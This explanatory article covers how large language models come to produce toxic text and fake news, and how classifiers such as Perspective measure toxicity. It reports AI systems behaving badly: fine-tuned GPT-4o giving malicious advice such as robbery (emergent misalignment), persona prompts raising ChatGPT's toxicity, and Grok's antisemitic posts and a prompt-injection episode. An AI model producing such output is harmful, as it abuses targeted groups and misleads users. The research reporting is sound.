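# Toxic language and fake news from large language models: how they arise, why they are treated as ethical problems, and what developers can do

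## What toxic text and fake news are, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many writing assistants and customer-service systems. The same models can produce insults and slurs, write false news reports on request, and give wrong accounts of events to people who only want to know what happened. Researchers, regulators and the companies that develop the models treat these outputs as ethical problems, even though much of this behaviour scores well on the measures that developers train for.

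Concern about toxic and misleading machine-written text predates the current models. In March 2016 Microsoft released an experimental chatbot named Tay, and within days the company apologised for its "offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay first parroted what Twitter users wrote to it and then produced racially charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*; a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed misleading news articles and automated abuse among the uses the company feared, and OpenAI at first held back the full version. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and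 American readers asked to judge whether a short news article was written by a person or by GPT-3 were right about 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Between Tay and GPT-3, fluent text became almost free to produce. Generating a hundred pages with GPT-3 took around 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. Propagandists could already lie without a machine, but someone had to spend time writing each article and abusive message. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, that a model can also translate a false story or rewrite it for a different audience within seconds. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, as OpenAI reported six months after announcing the model. These figures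 show how easily plausible text can be produced, but they are little evidence that it reaches readers or changes their minds.

### From the start of a sentence to a chatbot's answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the beginning "The council says the tap water is", a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might assign 60% to "safe", 6% to "brown" and 1% to "poisoned", with the remaining third spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the sentence, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word news article takes several hundred such steps.

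The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the page continued with "safe", the penalty in the example is about 0.5; if it continued with "poisoned", the penalty is about 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the water was in fact poisoned, whether the sentence was a decent thing to write, or whether the text came from a conspiracy site or a laboratory report.

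OpenAI trained GPT-2 in this way on 8 million web pages. As a rough check on quality, it used only pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) searched that collection and an open copy of it and still found a significant amount of offensive and factually unreliable material. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a review written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trace misinformation partly to the models' statistical methods, which are poorly suited to distinguishing correct statements from incorrect ones. Models still get a great deal right because the true statement is also the common one on many subjects, but they are more likely to err where it isn't.

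Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. It continues a text in the style in which it began, which is why OpenAI described GPT-2 as "chameleon-like". It tends to follow a headline and dateline with a news report, and a furious forum post with another furious post.

Picking the next token from the probabilities is called sampling. Always taking the most likely token tends to produce flat, repetitive prose, so software normally draws a token at random, weighted by probability, and the same prompt can give a different answer each time. A single test of a model can therefore miss a rare word. If "poisoned" has a probability of 1% at one spot, one draw will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that it turns up at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, in 25 draws and about 63% in 100. Gehman and colleagues therefore drew 25 continuations from each of their prompts and looked at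 the worst of them. Before each draw, they also kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, as many systems do. This removes very unlikely words, but not a toxic word that the preceding text has made likely.

A base model makes a poor chatbot because it may continue a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, usually on example conversations first, and then have it produce several answers to the same request. People choose the better answer, or another model does so by applying written rules. In preference training, the model's parameters are then adjusted to make answers of the preferred sort more probable. The result is a chat model, which follows instructions and declines some of them. Preference training changes the probabilities but does not remove toxic or false pages from the pretraining data.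 It is also limited by the judgment of the people or models that supply the preferences. A rater who cannot check a confident falsehood may mark it as the better answer. Another limit is that the preference data come mostly from a small set of widely used languages (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*).

The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that puts it into a product is the deployer. Often one company is both. The deployer usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. A bank might use one to tell the model to answer questions about accounts, stay polite and avoid politics. The model receives the system prompt as text, like the rest of its input, but developers train chat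 models to give it priority. A few lines can therefore make every answer the product gives better or worse. Dan and colleagues cite experiments in which system prompts that assigned the model a persona increased its toxic output.

Pretraining ends at some date, so a model's parameters contain nothing about the latest news. Many chatbots make up for this with web search. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the user's question. The model then generates its answer from all of this text, one token at a time. Search can correct errors the model absorbed in pretraining, but it can also introduce falsehoods that the model would not have produced alone. Wei and colleagues warn that a fact-checking system of this design may reach a misleading conclusion if someone has planted false documents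 among its sources.

### Toxic text and hate speech

The word "toxicity" came into this research from online comment moderation. Most studies borrow their definition from Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments automatically. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition depends on how a comment affects the conversation, not on whether it is true, whether it is legal, or whom it is about.

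Researchers cannot read millions of outputs by hand, so they use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how toxic a text is. In practice, "toxic" means that a text scores above some threshold. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's score, which runs from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.5. They interpreted the score as the probability that a text is toxic, which makes it a poor measure of severity. A mild insult that everyone would recognise can score higher than a vicious remark that some readers would miss. Perspective has separate scores for severe toxicity, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The service closes after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will have to find another way to measure toxicity.

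Hate speech partly overlaps with toxicity. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another identity factor. It excludes remarks about governments, religious leaders or the tenets of a faith. International human rights law has no agreed definition of hate speech, but it prohibits the narrower category of incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Swearing at a referee is toxic but is not hate speech, while a calm paragraph arguing that members of one religion can never be loyal citizens is hate speech even if it contains no rude words. Dan and colleagues call hidden toxicity "implicit toxicity" and include sarcasm and condescension in it. They note that such language is harder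 to detect and reduce, and that communities differ over what counts as toxic, since some groups have reclaimed words that are still insults when others use them.

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot what a shop sign in a segregated American town said in 1950, and the answer quotes the slur on the sign. A bully would use the same word, but the answer attacks nobody, and a softened version would teach pupils something false about the period. A developer who defines toxicity as a list of forbidden words will block this answer and allow the calm paragraph about disloyal citizens.

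### False content and concealed campaigns

People use the terms for false content loosely. In its 2020 European Democracy Action Plan, the European Commission reserves "misinformation" for false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, such as a bogus remedy that someone passes to a relative in good faith. Wei and colleagues use the word for false or misleading information regardless of intent. The wider sense suits machine-written text better, because a model may produce the same false paragraph for a propagandist who ordered it or for a student who asked an honest question, and nobody can tell which from the paragraph.

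The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain. Fake news is a narrower category. *The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2018) defines it as fabricated information that copies the form of news but lacks its intent and its organisational process, meaning the editorial routines newsrooms use to check what they print. The Council of Europe's report *Information Disorder* rejects the term as inadequate and increasingly politicised, since politicians apply it to coverage they dislike. Lazer and colleagues knew of this objection but kept the term for its scientific value.

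The definition of fake news as text that copies the form of news but not the process of reporting it fits language models well. Learning to predict the next token teaches a model the form of a news article, such as the dateline, the neutral tone and the quotation from an official in the third paragraph. The reporting process leaves much less of a trace in the text. Because pretraining uses only the text, it may have no way to distinguish an article whose reporter called an official from one whose author invented the official.

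An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shift opinion, with or without false claims. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), takes up this point for foreign campaigns. It proposes to define them by conduct, as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The definition covers proxies that a state finances and controls covertly, and the EEAS lists fake social media accounts among the methods.

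A foreign ministry could run an account in the name of a retired nurse and, before an election, post every day about the closure of the local hospital, wording each post differently. If the hospital really did close, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because the deception is about who is posting and why. A chat model that reliably declined to write falsehoods could still write all of these posts.

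### Three routes to harm

Text of these kinds can do harm in three ways, and the difference between them lies in what the person at the keyboard wanted.

Sometimes a model produces toxic text that nobody asked for, which researchers call toxic degeneration. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model of that name, describes such text as "unintentionally toxic", and Gehman and colleagues showed that it can follow from prompts that look innocuous. Even a low rate is a concern in a product that many people use. According to *GLaM*, one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for most applications.

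In other cases, a user asks for toxic or false text, such as a hundred abusive messages to send to a rival or a news report of a riot that never took place, and the model supplies it. The model has followed its instructions well, and the writing may be excellent. Any fault lies in the request and in the model's compliance with it.

The remaining route to fake news involves users who want the truth. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether a minister has resigned, and the chatbot repeats a rumour from its pretraining text or from a page it found in a search. The user has no bad purpose for a developer to detect, and a polite, fluent answer makes the problem worse because it gives the user less reason to check.

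Weidinger and colleagues made nearly the same distinctions when they sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas, with toxicity, misinformation and malicious use in separate ones. The separation matters because a remedy for one problem may not fix another. Training a model to refuse requests for propaganda doesn't help the person who asked an honest question about the minister. Still, a real case can fall into more than one category. Tay's parroting gave its abusers what they wanted, and the posts it went on to generate reached people who had asked for nothing. A false article that somebody orders from a model can end up on a web page, where another person's chatbot finds it and repeats it as news, and where a developer may later collect it as training text.

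## How a model comes to produce toxic language

A chatbot produces insults the same way it produces other text, by sampling one token at a time. The chance of an insult depends on how probable insulting tokens are at that point in the text. The training data give these tokens some probability, and the words already in the model's input can raise it a great deal. Which token the software draws is also partly random. In a chat model, preference training has lowered the probability of insulting tokens, but a new system prompt or further training can raise it again.

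### Toxic pages in the training data

Much of what researchers know about how this process starts comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The study is dated, because Gehman and colleagues tested base models from 2018 to 2020 that had no preference training. But its account of where the toxicity comes from remains relevant, because developers still pretrain on web text.

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score the toxicity of GPT-2's training documents and of the open copy. In OpenAI's collection, 4.3% of documents (around 340,000) scored 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in the copy. OpenAI's collection had about twice the share of toxic documents even though OpenAI had ignored links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. Gehman and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of what people post online is abusive or toxic. The copy falls within that range, and OpenAI's collection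 is somewhat above it.

Researchers could trace many documents in a copy of GPT-2's training data because it included their web addresses. News sites rated lower for factual reliability tended to have a larger share of toxic pages, though the correlation was moderate (−0.35). At least 272,000 documents in GPT-2's training data came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 had been shared in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted, including one called WhiteRights. To some extent, a model therefore learns toxic language and falsehoods from the same pages.

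Finding toxic pages in the training data does not prove that they affect the output. Gehman and colleagues therefore had five models generate text given only the marker that opens a document. In 100 attempts, each model's worst text could be expected to score above 0.5 for toxicity, and for most models 1,000 attempts were enough to pass 0.9. GPT-1, whose training corpus of English books was itself fairly toxic, needed the fewest attempts. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents alone. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts rose from 33% to 93%. Further training on clean documents lowered the chance but did not eliminate it.

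A model retains toxic language from pretraining because it helps the model predict text. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, so a model that gave a slur a probability of zero would incur an infinite penalty the first time the slur appeared. A base model that could not produce slurs would therefore be worse at predicting its training data.

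### What the prompt contributes

For the main experiment, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the open copy, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as a prompt. Perspective rated about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. Each model produced 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

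The study reports two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, expected maximum toxicity would be 0.5 and toxicity probability would be 67%.

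| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (small version) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 0.52 | 0.73 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.49 | 0.71 | 44% | 82% |

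GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the small GPT-2 but was no less toxic. CTRL, a model that takes a code word for the kind of text it should produce, was much less toxic than the others when it generated Wikipedia-style text with no opening text to continue. When it was given the first half of a sentence from elsewhere on the web, it was nearly as toxic as they were. A prompt can evidently outweigh much of what a model learned from cleaner sources.

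The figures of 48% and 50% are not rates for ordinary writing, because the researchers wanted plenty of toxic examples and chose sentences so that half of them scored 0.5 or more as a whole. Only about 22,000 of the first halves scored that high, so at least 27,000 of the harmless-looking prompts must come from sentences that became toxic in the second half. A model that predicts text well will sometimes complete these prompts with toxic language too.

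For 1,225 of the prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to end inside an open quotation or on the first words of a stock phrase, such as "full of". This is what one would expect from a program that predicts the next token, because people on the web quote others who are angry, and "full of" often starts an insult.

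### Chance, and a billion replies

Toxicity probability depends heavily on the number of draws, because a toxic reply, like the rare word "poisoned", is more likely to appear at least once in a larger sample. If a chatbot answers a question with a toxic reply 1% of the time, 25 independent replies have about a 22% chance of including at least one. A user who keeps regenerating an answer and posts a screenshot of the worst one is following the same procedure as Gehman and colleagues.

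By the same arithmetic, GPT-2's 48% is consistent with an average rate of toxic text per continuation anywhere between 2.6% and 48%. The rate would be 2.6% if every non-toxic prompt carried an equal risk, and 48% if about half of the prompts always led to toxic text and the others never did. Toxicity probability alone is not enough to determine where the true average lies in this range.

Even a very low rate of toxic replies produces many of them in a widely used product. If one reply in a million is toxic, a billion replies will contain about a thousand toxic ones. For an even chance of no toxic replies in a billion, the rate would have to be below one in 1.4 billion. An ordinary test before release would probably miss the problem. A developer who sampled 100,000 replies from a model with a rate of one in a million would have a 90% chance of finding no toxic ones. It would take about 3 million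 replies in a row without a toxic one to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

These calculations use the same risk for every conversation, which is too low for some and too high for others. A request for a pie recipe carries almost no risk. Toxic replies are concentrated in heated threads and in conversations where people try to provoke them, and a single reply there is also more likely to attract attention.

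### What preference training changes

Chat models produce much less toxic text than the base models they come from. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave the same prompts to base models and to the instruction-following versions released by their developers. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity figure fell from 20.3% in the base version to 2.6% in the chat version for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B. On toxic prompts, the drop was proportionally much smaller, from 98.8% to 62.8% for Llama and from 99.5% to 79.3% for Mistral.

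These figures are not comparable with the 48% for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues also call their measure toxicity probability, but they describe it as an average score across outputs. Even that description fits their results badly, since some of these averages are higher than the expected maximum for the same model and prompts. The direction of the change and the contrast between the two kinds of prompt are clear enough, but the size of the effect is less certain. The models are also small and date from 2022 to 2024, so the rates do not apply to the much larger chat products of 2025 and 2026.

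One likely reason for the weaker effect on toxic prompts is that a chat model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to avoid abuse. A person who supplies half of an abusive sentence seems to want the model to finish it.

### Personas

A system prompt can make a model more likely to produce toxic language. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, used system prompts to tell ChatGPT to speak exactly like each of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". They then asked for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, mostly with requests of the form "Say something bad about" the subject, and kept the most toxic of five answers.

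Without a persona, ChatGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.11 and answered only 13% of requests designed to draw out toxic remarks. With the persona of "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and answered 96% of them. With "a good person", it scored 0.06. Its scores averaged 0.40 with the personas of dictators and 0.15 with those of businesspeople. With the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali, its score was roughly three times as high as with no persona.

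Most of the requests asked for something nasty, so the experiment measured two effects of the persona together, fewer refusals and harsher language. Deshpande and colleagues also had ChatGPT complete 2,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which contain no such request. The score for "a bad person" was still 0.42, against 0.09 with no persona, but dictators averaged only 0.16. A blunt description of bad character had a strong effect in both settings, while a historical name had an effect mainly when the user asked for abuse. These results are for an old version of ChatGPT, from March 2023.

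Preference training makes a model likely to write politely when it responds as a helpful assistant. Giving the model a persona, such as a bully or a tyrant, turns the conversation into a different kind of text. The pretraining data contain many examples of how such people talk, so the model can produce toxic language when it imitates them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can have a similar effect without anyone mentioning a persona. Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model, which means training it a little more on examples from their own field. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

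Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and also obtained it by training on bad advice. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than almost comically wrong advice, which makes bad training examples harder to catch by reading through them.

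Wang and colleagues then looked for the change inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which people can interpret. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned copies, such answers became rarer.

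These features appear to come from stories. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models and searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for their likely sources. The search repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%. The likely explanation is that a model learns to write as many kinds of character during pretraining, and that examples of harmful advice make a malicious character more probable in every conversation, much as the words "a bad person" do in a system prompt.

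How often this happens is less settled. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions they had picked for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven affected runs, the misalignment appeared late enough that stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill.

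Fine-tuning on bad advice may be more likely to make a model misaligned than fine-tuning on bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which one mid-sized open model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and never after fine-tuning on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning in medicine, finance or sport. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service transcripts has some reason to check for rude or reckless answers outside customer service.

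Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent towards people or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment in this research therefore differs from toxicity, because it includes a polite recommendation to commit fraud but excludes mere rudeness. They also found the misalignment easy to undo, as about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code.

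### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

The best-documented recent case of a toxic chatbot involved most of these causes at once. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, operates inside the social network X, where users can tag it in any thread and receive a public reply. Musk had complained that it was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly.

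Over that weekend, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. The new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Fortune (2025) noted that the permission applied only to well-supported claims. An earlier version had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media.

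On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic replies. A troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had mocked children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with it, and described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled Grok's replies on X that afternoon, California time, and removed posts. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

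xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and blamed a different change from the one at the weekend. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company attributes the posts to "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. By xAI's account, an update late on 7 July had caused this code to add a forgotten set of instructions to Grok's input, and they stayed there for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a software blog, reproduces the three lines that xAI singled out after testing the instructions in various combinations. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response, and the last asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to follow the earlier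 posts in a thread, hate speech included, when it should have declined.

A hateful thread makes a hateful continuation probable. Preference training normally counteracts this, but an instruction to match the thread's tone works against that training. The instruction brings back the kind of toxic degeneration that *RealToxicityPrompts* measured in base models.

xAI's explanation fits the timing, since the posts started within hours of the update and not at the weekend. But it rests on the company's own tests, and a leftover piece of code is a more comfortable culprit than a decision to make Grok less politically correct. Both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July, so timing alone cannot rule out that they acted together. The statement also describes the fault as independent of the language model underneath. That is only partly convincing, because instructions can bring out only what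 a model has learned to produce. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, the journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common.

There is independent evidence that xAI's prompts could change Grok's answers a great deal. In May 2025 Grok inserted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI traced this to an unauthorised change in the system prompt. The technology site The Decoder reported that *The New York Times* later asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different dates, and that the answers shifted with the prompts. That test concerned political slant, not abuse. After the apology, xAI revised the prompts and again instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, this time on condition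 that empirical evidence supported them. It also instructed Grok to treat the subjective views of X users, like those of the media, as biased.

Grok has produced toxic text since, though not always for the same reason. In November 2025 it posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers (Adamson, 2025, *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*). Later posts from Grok's account acknowledged the error, and Grok answered accurately about Auschwitz when the Associated Press tested it that week (Associated Press report in Newsday). X gave no explanation.

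In March 2026, users asked Grok for "vulgar" comments and told it not to hold back, and it responded with abuse of Islam and Hinduism and the false claim that Liverpool supporters caused the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, as Harris (2026) reported for Sky News in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Some similar requests received no reply, which Harris took as a possible sign that xAI had blocked certain words. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text that they had placed in their own profiles, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

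## How toxicity is measured, and what the scores miss

Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, so the rates they reported include only what it detected. Most studies of toxic output also depend on a classifier, and the classifier's errors become errors in their results.

### From labelled comments to a score

Toxicity classifiers are trained on comments that people have labeled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early model from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective. Raters labeled 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, marking a comment as toxic if it was rude enough to drive someone out of the discussion. A neural network then learned to predict these labels from the text. Later versions of Perspective learned from millions of comments, each labeled with the share of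 raters who called it toxic. A comment that six out of ten raters call toxic is labeled 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023).

Jigsaw rescales the network's output so that users can read it as a probability. About 70% of comments that score 0.7 should be toxic by the raters' standard. This works only for text that resembles the comments Jigsaw used for the rescaling. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, criticises scores that depend on an artificial balance of toxic and harmless comments. If half the comments in the rescaling set were toxic, a score of 0.5 would mean that the wording is as typical of toxic comments as of harmless ones. On a website where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment with that score would have a 5% chance of being toxic, not 50%.

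The score at which a text counts as toxic also varies. *RealToxicityPrompts* uses 0.5, while some other studies use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often do not report their cut-off.

To check Perspective, three members of Gehman's team judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.83 with Perspective's scores for the web documents but only 0.65 for GPT-2's texts. With only 100 texts, the true correlation for GPT-2 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.75. Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote, and GPT-2's short fragments are a different kind of text.

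A newer test, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Perspective's F1 was 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on text from GPT-4. Much of this gap comes from the mix of texts. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.46 on the GPT-4 texts.

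### False alarms about identity and dialect

Early versions of Jigsaw's model gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so these figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The model had learned this pattern and applied it to a sentence that wasn't toxic.

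As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that used such identity terms to the training data. They tested the new model on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I hate all" followed by a group's name. The chance that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, with almost no loss on ordinary comments. Adding the same amount of random Wikipedia text did not help.

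The problem has persisted in other classifiers. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. In Becker and colleagues' test, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The researchers attribute the errors to their own cut-offs, because the problem did not appear in the original study's results. A cut-off that works well on average can still work badly for one group.

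Dialect causes similar errors. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an inoffensive equivalent of "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective gave the first a score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), who used this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, also trained classifiers on two sets of labelled tweets. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second, which marked tweets as abusive, the error rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same bias with all five datasets they tested.

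These error rates are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct, but the labels can depend on whether raters know a tweet's dialect. Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them each tweet's likely dialect. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, raters who were told the dialect gave an average score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 among those who weren't. If the informed raters were right, some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged by the classifiers were also false alarms.

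### Hate in polite language

A 2021 study of prominent American drag queens on Twitter found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A classifier that reacts to rude words will flag friends who trade mock insults but miss hate speech written in calm, polite language.

ToxiGen, a test set from 2022, addresses this weakness. It contains 274,000 machine-written statements about protected groups, some toxic and some benign, and most of the toxic ones are implicit. A classifier that depends on vocabulary can miss hateful statements that contain no slur and flag benign ones that merely name a group. *RealToxicityPrompts* is poorly suited to finding such errors. It used Perspective both to select the prompts and to score the results, so any hateful sentence that Perspective missed went into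 the set as harmless.

Coded language can also evade the classifier. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites an experiment in which rewriting messages with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered their Perspective scores. Averaging the raters' votes may contribute to this. If only two raters in ten recognise a code, the comment's label is 0.2, and the classifier learns to treat similar comments as harmless.

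Perspective supports 18 languages, but its scores are not comparable between them. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, and another in which German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. A chatbot could therefore look safer in Hindi than in German while being equally abusive in both. Dan and colleagues describe a better approach in RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 28 languages that native speakers annotated. Translating everything into English first is a weaker solution because a translation program can add or hide toxicity.

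### Disagreement and missing context

People often disagree about what is offensive. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, two raters gave the same answer 76% of the time when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, and 74% when asked whether it offended them. Many of these matches would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for the first question and 0.30 for the second.

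Some of this disagreement reflects the raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that raters with more racist beliefs tended to be more lenient towards anti-Black remarks and stricter about African American English. The raters' own race did not affect their ratings of African American English, so recruiting a more diverse group may not be enough to remove the bias. Jigsaw's own research found that a rater's identity affects labels on comments about identity. Perspective's documentation does not identify the raters or include their instructions, so outsiders cannot explain the biases they find.

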